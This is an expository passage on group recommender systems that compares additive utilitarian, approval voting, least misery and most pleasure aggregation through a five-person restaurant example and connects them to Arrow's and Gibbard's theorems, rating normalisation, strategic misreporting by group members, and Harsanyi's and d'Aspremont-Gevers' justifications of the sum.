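# Four ways to combine ratings into a group recommendation: additive utilitarian, approval voting, least misery and most pleasure

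## How four rules turn a table of ratings into one choice

A recommender system estimates which items, such as films, songs or restaurants, a person will like and suggests the most promising ones. A group recommender does this for several people who will share the item, such as a family watching television, colleagues going out to eat or strangers exercising in the same gym. It starts with a rating of how much each member likes each item and must produce one suggestion, or one ranked list, for the whole group. When tastes differ, someone usually gets less than they hoped for, and the system needs a rule to decide who that is.

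Four rules have become standard. Additive utilitarian picks the item with the highest sum of ratings. Approval voting picks the item with the most ratings at or above a threshold. Least misery picks the item whose lowest rating is highest, and most pleasure picks the item with the highest single rating. Researchers call such rules "aggregation strategies". The four are simple, and researchers still use them both to make recommendations and as baselines for more elaborate methods. For example, *Consensus vs. Dissent* (2026), which brings language models into group recommendation, uses six rules, including these four.

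The first group recommenders appeared around 2000. MusicFX chose the music station in a company fitness centre, INTRIGUE suggested sights to tour groups, and PolyLens (O'Connor, Cosley and colleagues, 2001) suggested films to people planning to go to the cinema together. *Recommendation to Groups* (Jameson and Smyth, 2007) splits group recommendation into four tasks: collecting the members' preferences, generating recommendations, presenting them, and helping the members to agree on one. The four rules belong to the second task, which has drawn by far the most research.

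### Where the merging happens

Systems collect ratings in different ways. Pocket RestaurantFinder, an early system for colleagues going out to eat, required each user to rate 15 types of cuisine, 17 amenities, three price categories and three ranges of travel time on a five-point scale. Flytrap, which selected music for a public room, instead logged the MP3 files that people played on their own computers. Most members have not rated most items, so the system usually has to predict the missing ratings. A common method is collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's rating from the ratings of people with similar tastes.

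The system can merge ratings at either of two points. One is after prediction. For each restaurant, the system predicts every member's rating and combines these predictions into a group rating. It then recommends the restaurant with the highest group rating. In *Algorithms for Group Recommendation*, Felfernig, Atas and colleagues (2018) call this "aggregated predictions". PolyLens worked this way, and its results page listed each member's predicted rating beside the group's.

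The system can instead combine information about the members before making a prediction. It merges their profiles, meaning their past ratings or recorded interests, into one group profile, then treats the group as a single user. Felfernig and colleagues call these "aggregated models". Let's Browse, which recommended web pages to people browsing together, described each person by a list of weighted keywords and combined the lists into one. With collaborative filtering, the system looks for other groups with similar profiles. In a worked example from Felfernig and colleagues, a group has never rated Yellowstone, but the two most similar groups gave it 4.0 and 4.5. The system predicts a rating of 4.49, the highest among the group's unrated destinations.

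Each order has its uses. A group profile is something that members can inspect and argue over once, instead of debating every museum separately, and it spares the operator from keeping a file on each person. But it can misfire. Jameson and Smyth, drawing on the PolyLens team's own analysis, point out that a group profile may lead to a film for which every single member's predicted rating is low, which cannot happen when the system merges the ratings themselves. (A third method, pooling each member's personal top picks into one list, leaves the real decision to the group. In the worst case every item on the list delights one member and appals the rest, and designers rarely consider it.)

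The four rules can merge ratings at either point. They are easiest to follow item by item on a finished table of ratings. The arithmetic is the same whether people entered the ratings or a system predicted them, and *From Group Recommendations to Group Formation* (Basu Roy, Lakshmanan and Liu, 2015) uses one symbol for both kinds of rating.

### The four formulas

Social choice theorists, who study how individual preferences become a collective choice, worked on this problem for elections and committees long before recommender systems existed. In 1950 Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting system can have all the properties that theorists had thought desirable. Masthoff (2004), in *Group modeling*, brought much of this material into the recommender field with a list of ten rules for choosing television items. By her account, the first five, which include additive utilitarian and approval voting,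 come from social choice theory, and the other five, which include least misery and most pleasure, come from the recommender setting itself. The literature often calls all four "social choice rules", which is a little loose because least misery and most pleasure are only inspired by the theory.

All four rules give every item a group score and then pick the item with the highest score. Mathematicians write the second step as "argmax", the argument (here, the item) at which a quantity reaches its maximum. In the notation used here, r(u, i) is member u's rating of item i, and t is the threshold, the lowest rating that counts as approval. The rules differ only in how they calculate the score.

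| Rule | Group score of item i | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Additive utilitarian | sum of r(u, i) over all members u | argmax of the sum |
| Approval voting | number of members u with r(u, i) ≥ t | argmax of the count |
| Least misery | minimum of r(u, i) over all members u | argmax of the minimum |
| Most pleasure | maximum of r(u, i) over all members u | argmax of the maximum |

Ranking the items by score gives a list instead of a single item. Two items can tie for the top score, and the formulas don't specify how to break the tie. Felfernig and colleagues mention random selection as one option.

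Many papers describe approval voting as counting the ratings "above" a threshold, which would leave out a rating exactly equal to it. Felfernig and colleagues use that wording too, but their formula has the "greater than or equal" sign, and this report follows the formula. Additive utilitarian is often called the "average" rule, because dividing every sum by the same number of members doesn't change the order, as long as everyone has rated everything. Basu Roy and colleagues call it "aggregate voting" and shorten that to AV, which a reader could easily take for approval voting.

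### Five people and four restaurants

Ana, Ben, Cam, Dee and Eli are choosing a restaurant to eat at together from four options, W, X, Y and Z. Each person has rated all four from 1 to 10, and a rating of 6 or more counts as approval. The last four columns of the table show the group scores under the four rules, with each rule's highest score in bold.

| | Ana | Ben | Cam | Dee | Eli | Sum | Approvals | Lowest | Highest |
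|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 10 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 22 | 1 | 2 | **10** |
| X | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 0 | **5** | 5 |
| Y | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 25 | **4** | 1 | 6 |
| Z | 9 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 3 | **34** | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Under the additive utilitarian rule, the group goes to Z. Its total of 34 is nine points ahead of X and Y, and that whole lead comes from three people who would be very happy there. Dee and Eli would not be, but their low ratings take little away from the total.

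Approval voting picks Y, which four of the five people approve, though none of them is enthusiastic about it. A 6 counts the same as a 10, and Eli's 1 counts the same as a 5, so the count doesn't reflect how weak the approvals are or how strongly Eli objects. The result also depends on whether a 6 counts as approval. If only ratings above 6 counted, Y would lose all four approvals and Z would win with three.

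Least misery picks X because every member rates it 5, while each of the other restaurants has at least one rating of 3 or lower. X wins even though no member approves of it. The rule uses only the lowest rating in each row, so X would still win if the first three members raised their ratings of Z from 9 to 10.

Most pleasure picks W on the strength of Ana's 10. The other four ratings could all fall to 1 without changing the result.

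With the same twenty ratings, a different dinner wins under each of the four rules. Three of the four winners also come last under at least one other rule. W wins under most pleasure but comes last on the sum. X wins under least misery but comes last under both approval voting and most pleasure. Y wins under approval voting but comes last under least misery. Only Z does well under every rule, winning on the sum and coming second under the other three.

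These ratings were chosen so that the rules disagree; in other published examples they agree more. Masthoff's table has three viewers, John, Adam and Mary, and ten items. Item F, rated 9, 9 and 8, wins or shares first place under additive utilitarian, least misery, and approval voting when ratings of 7 or more count as approval. It loses under most pleasure because three other items each have a 10 from at least one viewer. One of these is item A, which John and Mary rate 10 and Adam rates 1. It is joint first under most pleasure, sixth under additive utilitarian, and last under least misery. In the travel example of Felfernig and colleagues, which has predicted ratings for five people and ten destinations, Beijing has the best average, 4.2, and also wins under approval voting if ratings of 4 or more count as approval. Least misery narrowly favors New York, 3.3 to 3.2. Under most pleasure,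 four destinations tie with a top rating of 5.0. The choice of rule matters most when one or two members' ratings differ from those of the rest of the group.

Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, showed participants tables much like the restaurant one. In these tables, invented groups of five people rated ten restaurants on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers set the approval threshold at 3 out of 5, the same proportion as 6 out of 10.

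### When one item is simply better

An item is Pareto dominated when another item is at least as good for every member and better for at least one. Choosing the dominated item is a mistake under any view of fairness, because it leaves somebody worse off and nobody better off than choosing the other. Masthoff lists a corresponding requirement among the properties that a good rule might have. If at least one member prefers one item to another and no member has the opposite preference, the first item should rank higher for the group. In her table, F dominates H because John and Mary prefer F and Adam rates the two equally.

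None of the four restaurants is dominated, because each is the sole favourite of at least one person: W of Ana, X of Eli, Y of Dee, and Z of both Ben and Cam. Moving the group from any restaurant to any other therefore makes someone worse off, so none of the four rules makes an obviously bad choice here. The rules differ in whose loss they count. If Ana had given W a 9 instead of a 10, however, Z would have dominated it, because Z would have been as good for Ana, Dee and Eli and far better for Ben and Cam.

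### Consensus-based, majority-based, borderline

The literature usually sorts the rules into three classes and credits this classification to *Analysis of Strategies for Building Group Profiles* (Senot, Kostadinov and colleagues, 2010). *Topology of communities for the collaborative recommendations to groups* (Bernier, Brun and colleagues, 2010), which shares several authors with that paper, defines the classes. Consensus-based rules take all members' preferences into account, and additive utilitarian is the standard example. Majority-based rules, such as approval voting, rely on the items that are most popular in the group. Borderline rules use only a subset of the preferences. Least misery and most pleasure are borderline rules because each scores an item by a single member's rating.

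The labels are useful but can be misread, especially "consensus-based". Here it means only that every rating enters the calculation at its full value. It does not imply agreement, as the word usually does, or that the members will accept the result. In the restaurant example, the consensus-based choice is Z, which two of the five members do not approve. Researchers find out separately whether people expect a group to agree on a recommendation, by asking them.

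The boundaries between the classes are also unclear. Approval voting also uses every member's rating, but reduces each one to a yes or a no. Least misery needs every rating in a row to find the minimum. Felfernig and colleagues classify "majority voting", which scores each item by its most common rating, as borderline rather than majority-based. A rule's formula is a better guide than its class for predicting what the rule will do to a particular group, because the formula shows which ratings can change the outcome.

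## What the ratings must mean, and how misreporting changes the result

The four rules treat a 9 from Ana and a 9 from Ben as the same number, whether or not Ana and Ben mean the same thing by it. Masthoff gives the example of Pete, who is always very negative, and Tim, who likes everything. A 7 from Pete may be higher praise than a 9 from Tim. All four rules depend in some form on what economists call interpersonal comparability, the assumption that it makes sense to compare one person's rating with another's. They also depend on members reporting their ratings truthfully, and the kind of false rating that benefits a member differs from rule to rule.

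### Arrow's theorem, and why ratings escape it

Kenneth Arrow started from people who only rank their options. Each person puts the options in order, with ties allowed, and nothing in the order shows how much better one option is than the next. Arrow looked for a procedure that turns everyone's rankings into one ranking for the group, and he wanted it to meet five conditions. In the modern form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out, they are:

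- Unrestricted domain: the procedure works for every possible combination of rankings. Three people ranking three options can already produce 2,197 combinations.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the group ranking puts x above y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the group ranking follows in every case, whatever the others want.
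- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's order of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y, and not on where anyone puts a third option.

Arrow's theorem shows that no procedure meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. Majority voting on pairs of options illustrates the problem. Suppose three people rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle and don't produce a group ranking.

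Arrow's theorem proves that five conditions cannot all hold together. It contains no measure of performance and compares no contexts, so it would stand even if one rule pleased every real group best. Papers on group recommendation sometimes cite it for a different claim, that a rule's performance depends on the context and no rule is likely to be best everywhere. That may well be true, but it has to be tested by experiment. Masthoff stays closer to the theorem, suggesting that it is arguably why different countries and institutions use different voting systems.

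Even on the correct reading, the theorem doesn't apply directly to the four rules, because they start from ratings, not rankings. Additive utilitarian, least misery and most pleasure meet all five conditions if the conditions are rewritten for ratings. These rules accept any table of ratings, and ordering items by a numerical score can't produce a cycle. If everyone rates x above y, then x has the higher sum, minimum and maximum. No member is a dictator, and each item's score depends only on its own ratings. Approval voting fails weak Pareto. If the approval threshold is 6 and everyone rates x 5 and y 4, neither item gets any approvals, so they tie even though everyone prefers x.

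Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that even ratings that show how strongly people feel don't avoid Arrow's theorem unless they are also comparable between people. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) gives a short argument. Suppose that each member has a private scale, so the group's ranking must stay the same when one member multiplies all their ratings by a positive number or adds a constant to them. Dee rates Y 6 and Z 4. Multiplying both by 4.5 and subtracting 17 gives 10 and 1. The same method turns any two different ratings into any other two in the same order. Under independence, the group's order of Y and Z can depend only on the members' ratings of those two restaurants. Since the size of the gap between each member's two ratings can't affect the result, only their order can, and Arrow's theorem applies again.

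So escaping Arrow's theorem depends on comparability, which Arrow rejected, writing that it "seems to make no sense" to add one person's utility to another's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he acknowledged late in life that letting voters grade the options as good or bad changes the nature of voting and falls outside his theorem. But Michael Morreau showed in 2016 that if people may have very different standards for awarding a grade, grades carry no more information than rankings, and a result much like Arrow's applies again. Pete and Tim are a mild example of this problem.

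### Which changes of scale leave the choice alone

The four rules don't all need the same kind of comparability. We can see what a rule assumes by changing the scale of the ratings and checking whether the same item still wins.

Suppose Eli is a harsh marker, and add 5 to all of Eli's ratings. W, X, Y and Z go from 3, 5, 1 and 3 to 8, 10, 6 and 8, which leaves Eli's order of preference and the gaps between the ratings unchanged. Every restaurant's sum rises by 5, so Z still wins under additive utilitarian, now with 39 against 30 for X and Y. The winner under least misery changes from X to Y, because Eli's 1 for Y has become a 6. All five members now rate Y 6, while the lowest rating for X is 5. Under most pleasure, Eli's new 10 for X ties with Ana's 10 for W.

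Approval voting still picks Y after this change, but only because Eli now approves all four restaurants, which adds one approval to each. If he added 3 to his ratings instead of 5, W, X and Z would reach or pass the threshold, but Y would be below it at 4. Y and Z would then tie with four approvals each.

Stretching one member's scale can change which option has the highest sum. If Eli marks out of 100 while the others mark out of 10, Eli's ratings become 30, 50, 10 and 30, and X wins with 70 against 61 for Z. Eli now rates X 20 points above Z, which outweighs the other four members' combined 11-point preference for Z.

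Least misery and most pleasure can pick a different winner when one member uses the scale differently, but not when everyone's ratings change in the same way and stay in the same order. For example, if every 5 in the original table becomes 8 and every 6 becomes 8.5, no rating overtakes another. X still has the best lowest rating and wins under least misery, while W still wins under most pleasure because Ana's 10 is still the highest rating. The additive winner, however, changes from Z to X, with sums of 40 for X, 35 for Y and 34 for Z. Y still wins under approval voting as long as the threshold also rises to 8.5.

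| Rule | Changes that never move the choice | What must be comparable between members |
|---|---|---|
| Additive utilitarian | Adding a different constant to each member's ratings; multiplying everyone's ratings by the same positive number | The size of a step on the scale |
| Approval voting | Any change that keeps each member's approved items approved and the rest not approved | What counts as approval |
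| Least misery, most pleasure | Any increasing change that applies to all members alike | The level that a rating stands for |

Additive utilitarian requires one point from Eli to mean as much as one point from Ana, though it can be used without knowing whether Eli is a harsh marker. It also requires equal steps along the scale, so that going from 4 to 5 is worth as much as going from 8 to 9. In an experiment on how satisfied viewers would be with a sequence of television items, Masthoff found signs that people treat ratings as non-linear, so these steps may not be equal in practice.

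Least misery and most pleasure do not require equal steps between ratings, but they do require ratings to be comparable across people, so that Eli's 3 means a worse evening than Dee's 4. This is hard to establish. Approval voting needs the least information if members mark for themselves which restaurants they would accept. If the system instead applies one threshold to everyone's ratings, it assumes that a 6 is the point of acceptance for both Pete and Tim.

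### What normalising gains and loses

To deal with people like Pete and Tim, Masthoff suggests normalising the ratings, which means adjusting each member's scale before merging. A mild way is to subtract each member's average rating from all their ratings. If everyone has rated everything, this changes every option's sum by the same amount, so the option with the highest sum stays the same. The results of the other methods can change. In the restaurant example, Z then wins under both least misery and most pleasure. It wins under least misery because Dee's 4 for Z is only 0.75 below Dee's average, while every other restaurant has at least one member who rates it 2 or more below their own average. It wins under most pleasure because Ben's 9 for Z is 3.5 above Ben's average, while Ana's 10 for W is only 2.5 above Ana's.

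A stronger method also adjusts for how widely each member's ratings are spread. Each member's lowest rating becomes 0, the highest becomes 1, and the rest fall in proportion between them. Member u's rating r(u, i) becomes (r(u, i) − lowest) / (highest − lowest), where "lowest" and "highest" are u's own lowest and highest ratings. The formula fails for a member who gives everything the same rating, because it divides by zero.

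| | Ana | Ben | Cam | Dee | Eli | Sum | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| X | 0 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.26 | 0 | 1 |
| Y | 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 2.27 | 0 | 1 |
| Z | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | **3.3** | 0 | 1 |

Z still has the highest sum, but all four restaurants now tie under both least misery and most pleasure. Each restaurant is somebody's favourite or joint favourite and somebody's least favourite or joint least favourite, so each has a 1 and a 0 in its row. With a longer list of restaurants, least misery could still choose among those that are nobody's least favourite. Most pleasure would still produce a tie unless the members shared a favourite, because every member's favourite scores 1.

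Rescaling prevents people from having more influence just because they use more of the scale. If Eli marked out of 100, rescaling would undo the effect completely. But a narrow range of ratings may reflect weak preferences, which rescaling exaggerates. Dee's ratings all lie between 4 and 6, perhaps because Dee is cautious with numbers, or perhaps because Dee doesn't much mind where the group eats. It's impossible to tell which from the ratings alone. On the original scale, Dee's preference for Y over Z is worth 2 points and Ben's preference for Z over Y is worth 3. After rescaling, Dee's is worth 1 and Ben's 0.43. If Dee doesn't much mind, the system now gives Dee's whim more than twice the weight of Ben's real preference.

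Rescaling also breaks Arrow's independence condition. If we add a fifth restaurant, V, and each member gives it the same rating as their current lowest (Ana 5, Ben 2, Cam 3, Dee 4 and Eli 1), V scores 0 for everyone and the other scores don't change. Y stays just ahead of X, by 2.27 to 2.26. If Dee then lowers V's rating from 4 to 1, Dee's scale becomes longer and Dee's rescaled rating of X rises from 0.5 to 0.8. X moves ahead of Y with 2.56, even though V is still last and nobody has changed their mind about X or Y.

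Despite these drawbacks, people seem to normalise ratings naturally. Masthoff's participants did so in the same experiment in which they treated ratings as non-linear.

### Four ways to lie about dinner

So far every member has been honest. Now suppose one member sees the whole table, knows the rule and reports whatever ratings will get the best dinner for themselves, while the others stay honest.

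Under least misery, X wins if everyone rates honestly, but Ben rates X only 5 and Z 9. If Ben keeps the 9 for Z and rates everything else 1, then W, X and Y each have a lowest rating of 1, and Z wins with a lowest rating of 3. Lowering only X, to 2, would be enough. The rule gives every member something close to a veto, which a dishonest member can use against restaurants they would happily eat at. If all five members gave a 1 to every restaurant except their favourite, every restaurant would have a lowest rating of 1, and the rule could not choose between them.

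According to Jameson, in *More Than the Sum of Its Members* (2004), an early version of MusicFX removed any genre that anyone in the fitness centre "hated". Some people noticed and forced an immediate change of music by saying they hated whatever was playing.

The sum is harder to manipulate. Dee would rather go to Y than Z, and Dee's strongest lie is to rate Y 10 and Z 1, but Z still wins, 31 to 29. On a scale from 1 to 10, a member can put at most nine points between two restaurants. Dee's honest ratings already put Y two points ahead of Z, so lying can cut Z's nine-point lead by only seven. No other member can gain by lying alone either. But Dee and Eli both prefer X to Z, and if each rates X 10 and Z 1, X wins, 35 to 29. By their honest ratings, Dee then gets a 5 instead of a 4, and Eli a 5 instead of a 3.

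Under approval voting, exaggerating a 6 into a 10 has no effect, because both count as one approval. A voter can gain, however, by withholding approval from an acceptable restaurant that would otherwise beat a better one. Ana, Ben and Cam all approve Y at 6 but rate Z 9, and Y wins by four approvals to three. If one of them drops Y to 5, Y and Z tie with three approvals each. If two do so, Z wins by three to two. Each lie changes one rating by only one point and would be hard to prove.

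Under most pleasure, people can help their favourite by overrating it. If Ben rates Z 10 instead of 9, it ties with Ana's W. He can't do better than a tie because the scale stops at 10, but anyone else can do the same for their own favourite. If all five do so, all four restaurants tie at 10, and whatever breaks the tie decides the recommendation.

### No rule is immune

Other voting systems share these weaknesses. *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) confirmed a conjecture that every significant voting system without an element of chance leaves room for strategic voting. The proof uses a more general theorem about what Gibbard called game forms. In a game form, each person chooses an action, or strategy, and each combination of strategies leads to one outcome. A strategy is dominant for a person if it serves that person's preferences at least as well as any other, whatever everyone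 else does. A game form is straightforward if everyone has a dominant strategy, whatever their preferences. Gibbard proved that every straightforward game form with at least three possible outcomes is dictatorial, meaning that one person can bring about any of the outcomes regardless of what the others do.

The theorem applies to ratings as well as rankings because it makes no assumption about what a strategy looks like. A strategy here is a column of four ratings, and each member can choose from 10,000 such columns. None of the four rules has a dictator, and if a fixed order breaks ties, each rule is a game form with four possible outcomes, so none can be straightforward.

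Under least misery, Ben's best ratings depend on Eli's. Suppose ties go to the restaurant that comes first in the alphabet. If Eli gives Z a 2, Ben can get Z only by giving both W and X a 1. If Eli gives Z a 1, those same ratings from Ben leave all four restaurants tied at 1, and the group goes to W, which Ben likes least. If Ben had rated honestly, the group would have gone to X.

*Allan Gibbard* (Vlek, 2009), a set of lecture slides on Gibbard's paper, sketches how the proof uses Arrow's theorem. The proof starts with a straightforward game form in which everyone plays their dominant strategies. It compares two outcomes by moving both to the top of everyone's preferences and seeing which one results. Comparing every pair produces a group ranking that meets all of Arrow's conditions except non-dictatorship. By Arrow's theorem, the ranking must have a dictator, and that person is also a dictator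 of the game form. Comparable ratings can avoid Arrow's theorem but not Gibbard's, because no procedure can check whether the ratings people report match what they feel.

As Vlek points out, the theorem means only that manipulation can't be ruled out, not that people can always manipulate. They may not know the others' ratings, may not work out which false ratings would help them, or may be too honest to give them. Jean-Charles de Borda's 18th-century voting method is easy to manipulate, and he is said to have replied indignantly to this objection that he had intended the method for honest people.

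Jameson reports a survey in which 22 technically oriented students filled in their hotel preferences for a group holiday, both independently and while seeing another member's answers. Very few were inclined to manipulate their answers or suspected that their friends would. Many moved their answers towards the other person's to make agreement easier, which is also misreporting, though well meant. Most said they would worry about manipulation in a group whose members knew and trusted each other less. The survey was small and the situation imaginary, but the MusicFX episode fits that worry, since it involved real users who merely happened to be exercising at the same time.

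### Designs that resist manipulation

Jameson's Travel Decision Forum helped people agree on what they wanted from a holiday before they looked at particular hotels. For each feature, such as a sauna, members marked a point on a scale from "Don't want it" to "Want it", and the system proposed one point for the whole group. Averaging the members' points would give them a reason to lie. If Claudia doesn't care about a sauna but sees that Ritchie and Tina want one, she can claim to dislike saunas strongly and pull the average down, perhaps to leave room for a feature she does want.

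The system could use the median instead. With three members, it proposes the middle of the three answers. A member whose answer is below the median can't lower it by answering lower still. They can change it only by answering above it, which moves the proposal further from what they want. Jameson values this method because almost anyone can understand how it works and why lying doesn't help. But in one example, the median took no account of Ritchie's strong dislike of a beauty farm.

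The median can't be manipulated, despite Gibbard's theorem, when members' preferences are restricted: each member has a favourite point on the scale and likes a proposal less the further it lies from that point. Restaurants can't be placed on a scale like this, and members can manipulate a rule that picks the restaurant with the highest median rating. Suppose three people rate restaurant P 8, 5 and 5, and restaurant Q 7, 4 and 9. Q wins with a median of 7 against 5. If the first person, who prefers P, lowers their rating of Q to 1, Q's median falls to 4 and P wins.

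Another approach is to have a computer search for a procedure. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm developed automated mechanism design, which takes a particular setting, including how likely the various preferences are, and generates a non-manipulable procedure with the best expected result for a chosen goal, such as the group's total satisfaction. Jameson and colleagues tried it for the Travel Decision Forum. Without extra constraints, the procedures often treated members unequally or involved chance, and some proposals seemed bizarre to people, such as a group preference higher than any member's own. The designers could rule out some of these problems, but the procedures were still harder to understand and remember than the median.

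Gibbard's 1973 theorem covers only procedures that don't involve chance. If the group drew a member's name at random and went to that person's favourite restaurant, nobody could gain by lying. In the restaurant example, Z would have two chances in five of being chosen and the others one in five each. But the draw would ignore how everyone else felt about the result, and a group that wanted that would have little need for ratings. Jameson advises designers to weigh the benefit of preventing manipulation against the drawbacks, and to consider whether a familiar rule that people can manipulate, such as averaging, might work better.

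## Additive utilitarian: the highest total

Defenders of the additive utilitarian rule think adding up ratings treats members equally, because a point of enjoyment counts the same whoever gets it. A large gain for some members can therefore outweigh a small loss for others. Ana, Ben and Cam each gain 4 points if the group goes to Z instead of X, while Dee loses 1 and Eli loses 2. The gains total 12 points and the losses total 3, so Z ranks higher.

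The name comes from utilitarianism, the ethical theory that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. Jeremy Bentham, who made the theory widely known, told his readers to add up the good and bad effects of an act on each person and "take the balance". But Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Bentham never argued for adding in particular, and that John Stuart Mill said little more. In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi provided an argument for adding.

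### Harsanyi's argument from gambles

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, derived the sum from the way people choose under risk. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of such choices, gives each outcome a number called its utility. The value of a gamble is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose Ann likes bananas most and coconuts least, and we set their utilities at 1 and 0. If she is indifferent between an apple for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut, an apple has a utility of 0.6.

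Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, state the argument with three premises:

- Each person's ranking of gambles follows expected utility theory.
- The group's ranking of gambles follows it too.
- If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for the group, and if it is also better for someone, it is better for the group.

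The last premise applies the Pareto principle to gambles. Harsanyi defended it as a form of individualism. On this view, a choice should be judged by its effects on individuals, and a state or a culture has no separate interests to weigh against theirs.

Suppose Ann is to get an apple and Bob a strawberry. Like Ann, Bob likes bananas most and coconuts least. In a "together" coin toss, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, and tails gives each of them a coconut. In an "either-or" toss, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob the strawberry. In both tosses, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. The tosses are therefore equally good for each of them, and by the Pareto premise they are equally good for the group.

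Let two coconuts be worth 0 to the group. The together toss is worth half the value of the apple and strawberry combined. The either-or toss is worth half the value of Ann's apple alone plus half that of Bob's strawberry alone. Since the two tosses are worth the same to the group, the combined value of the apple and strawberry is the sum of their separate values. When only Ann's fruit varies, the group's ranking must follow Ann's, so the apple's separate value is Ann's utility for it multiplied by some weight. The same is true of Bob's strawberry.

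The result is a weighted sum, which Mongin (1994) writes as u = Σ aᵢuᵢ + b, where aᵢ is person i's weight and b is a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. The premises require positive weights but not equal ones. For equal weights, we also need a common scale of well-being and impartiality, the principle that it doesn't matter who has which level of well-being.

Each premise has its critics. The either-or toss always leaves one person with a coconut while the other gets something better, so people who value equality for its own sake may prefer the together toss and reject the Pareto premise. Others, starting with the economist Peter Diamond in 1967, doubt that the group's ranking should follow expected utility theory. If Ann and Bob have equal claims to a single apple, tossing a coin for it seems fairer than handing it to Ann, but expected utility theory ranks the toss no higher.

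The proof is also hard to apply to group recommendation, because it changes Ann's fruit while Bob's stays the same, and a group recommender can't separately change the outcomes of five people at one restaurant. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk reply that ethical theory can consider merely possible situations. The theorem can also be proved without assuming that outcomes vary separately, but the weights are then not unique.

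### From utilities to ratings

Amartya Sen accepted that utilities derived from gambles might add up in this way, but denied that they must measure well-being. Suppose utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a total utility of about 4.5, while two people with 10 and 0 have about 3.2. Both pairs have the same total well-being, but adding utilities favours the equal pair. Philosophers call this view prioritarianism because it gives priority to people who are worse off.

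Harsanyi's theorem leads to utilitarianism only if we assume that utility increases linearly with well-being. A person should then be indifferent between keeping their current well-being and taking a gamble with equal chances of doubling it or reducing it to zero. Few people would accept this implication at first sight.

Harsanyi has defenders on this point. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) start from the utilitarian ranking of riskless outcomes and assume it can extend to gambles in a way that meets the theorem's conditions. They conclude that the theorem then yields a weighted utilitarian sum. Greaves argues that "well-being" had no precise scale before decision theory, so Harsanyi was free to measure it by utility.

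Neither defence applies to the ratings in a group recommender. Ana rated a dinner 9, but nobody asked her which gamble would be as good. Even if Harsanyi was right about utilities, adding ratings is justified only if each extra point adds the same amount of utility. In Masthoff's table, item E has ratings of 10, 7 and 9 and item F has 9, 9 and 8, so they tie for first place with 26. If we add the square roots of the ratings instead, F wins by 8.83 to 8.81. Multiplying the ratings also puts F first. But Masthoff suspected that steps near the ends of the scale are larger than steps in the middle, and tried a conversion, for measuring viewers' satisfaction, that turns 7, 8, 9 and 10 into 4, 9, 16 and 25. If we add those numbers, E wins by 45 to 41.

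Evidence about people's judgements gives Harsanyi's approach only limited support. *To Be or not To Be Involved* (2006) used a questionnaire experiment to test whether people rank distributions of income among several persons as they rank risky payoffs to themselves, and found systematic differences across cultural backgrounds. People may be wrong to treat the two cases differently, but a designer can't assume that a group's view of a fair dinner follows from its members' attitudes to risk.

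### Four axioms for the sum

d’Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, reached the sum without gambles. They proved that, with at least three items, it is the only way of turning ratings into a group ranking that meets four axioms:

- Independence: Arrow's condition that a third item can't affect the group's order of two others.
- Strong Pareto: if every member rates x at least as high as y, x ranks at least as high, and if some member rates x higher, x ranks strictly higher.
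- Anonymity: swapping the members' names changes nothing.
- Invariance to individual origins: the ranking stays the same if we add a different constant to each member's ratings, or multiply everyone's ratings by the same positive number.

The proof shows that two items with equal totals must tie. Restaurants X and Y, for example, both have 25 points. Anonymity, together with independence and strong Pareto, lets us sort each restaurant's ratings in ascending order. Invariance lets us subtract the same amount from both restaurants' ratings in any position, so in each position we subtract the smaller rating from both. We repeat these two steps until every rating is zero.

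| After each round | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Start, in ascending order | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 1, 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| Round 1 | 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Round 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 3 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| Round 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Round 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| Round 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Two rows of zeros must tie, and no step changed the group's order of the two restaurants, so X and Y must tie as well. If one item has a higher total, we can lower one of its ratings until the totals match. The lowered version then ties with the other item, so by strong Pareto the original ranks above both.

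A critic who cares about the worst-off member should reject invariance. If adding 5 to all of Eli's ratings changes nothing, the ranking can't depend on whether Eli was already badly off. D'Aspremont and Gevers acknowledge that this axiom builds in the sum's complete indifference to how well-being is distributed. They also doubt that it is natural to allow comparisons of gains but not of levels, since if we can compare the size of two people's gains, we can presumably compare their levels too. When they replace the axiom with one that allows comparisons of levels but not of gains, and add two mild conditions that the sum also meets, they get a refined version of least misery instead.

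### Dominated items and indifferent members

Strong Pareto guarantees that a Pareto dominated item never wins. If Z is at least as good as W for everyone and better for someone, every rating in Z's total is at least as large as the matching rating in W's, and at least one is larger, so Z's total is higher.

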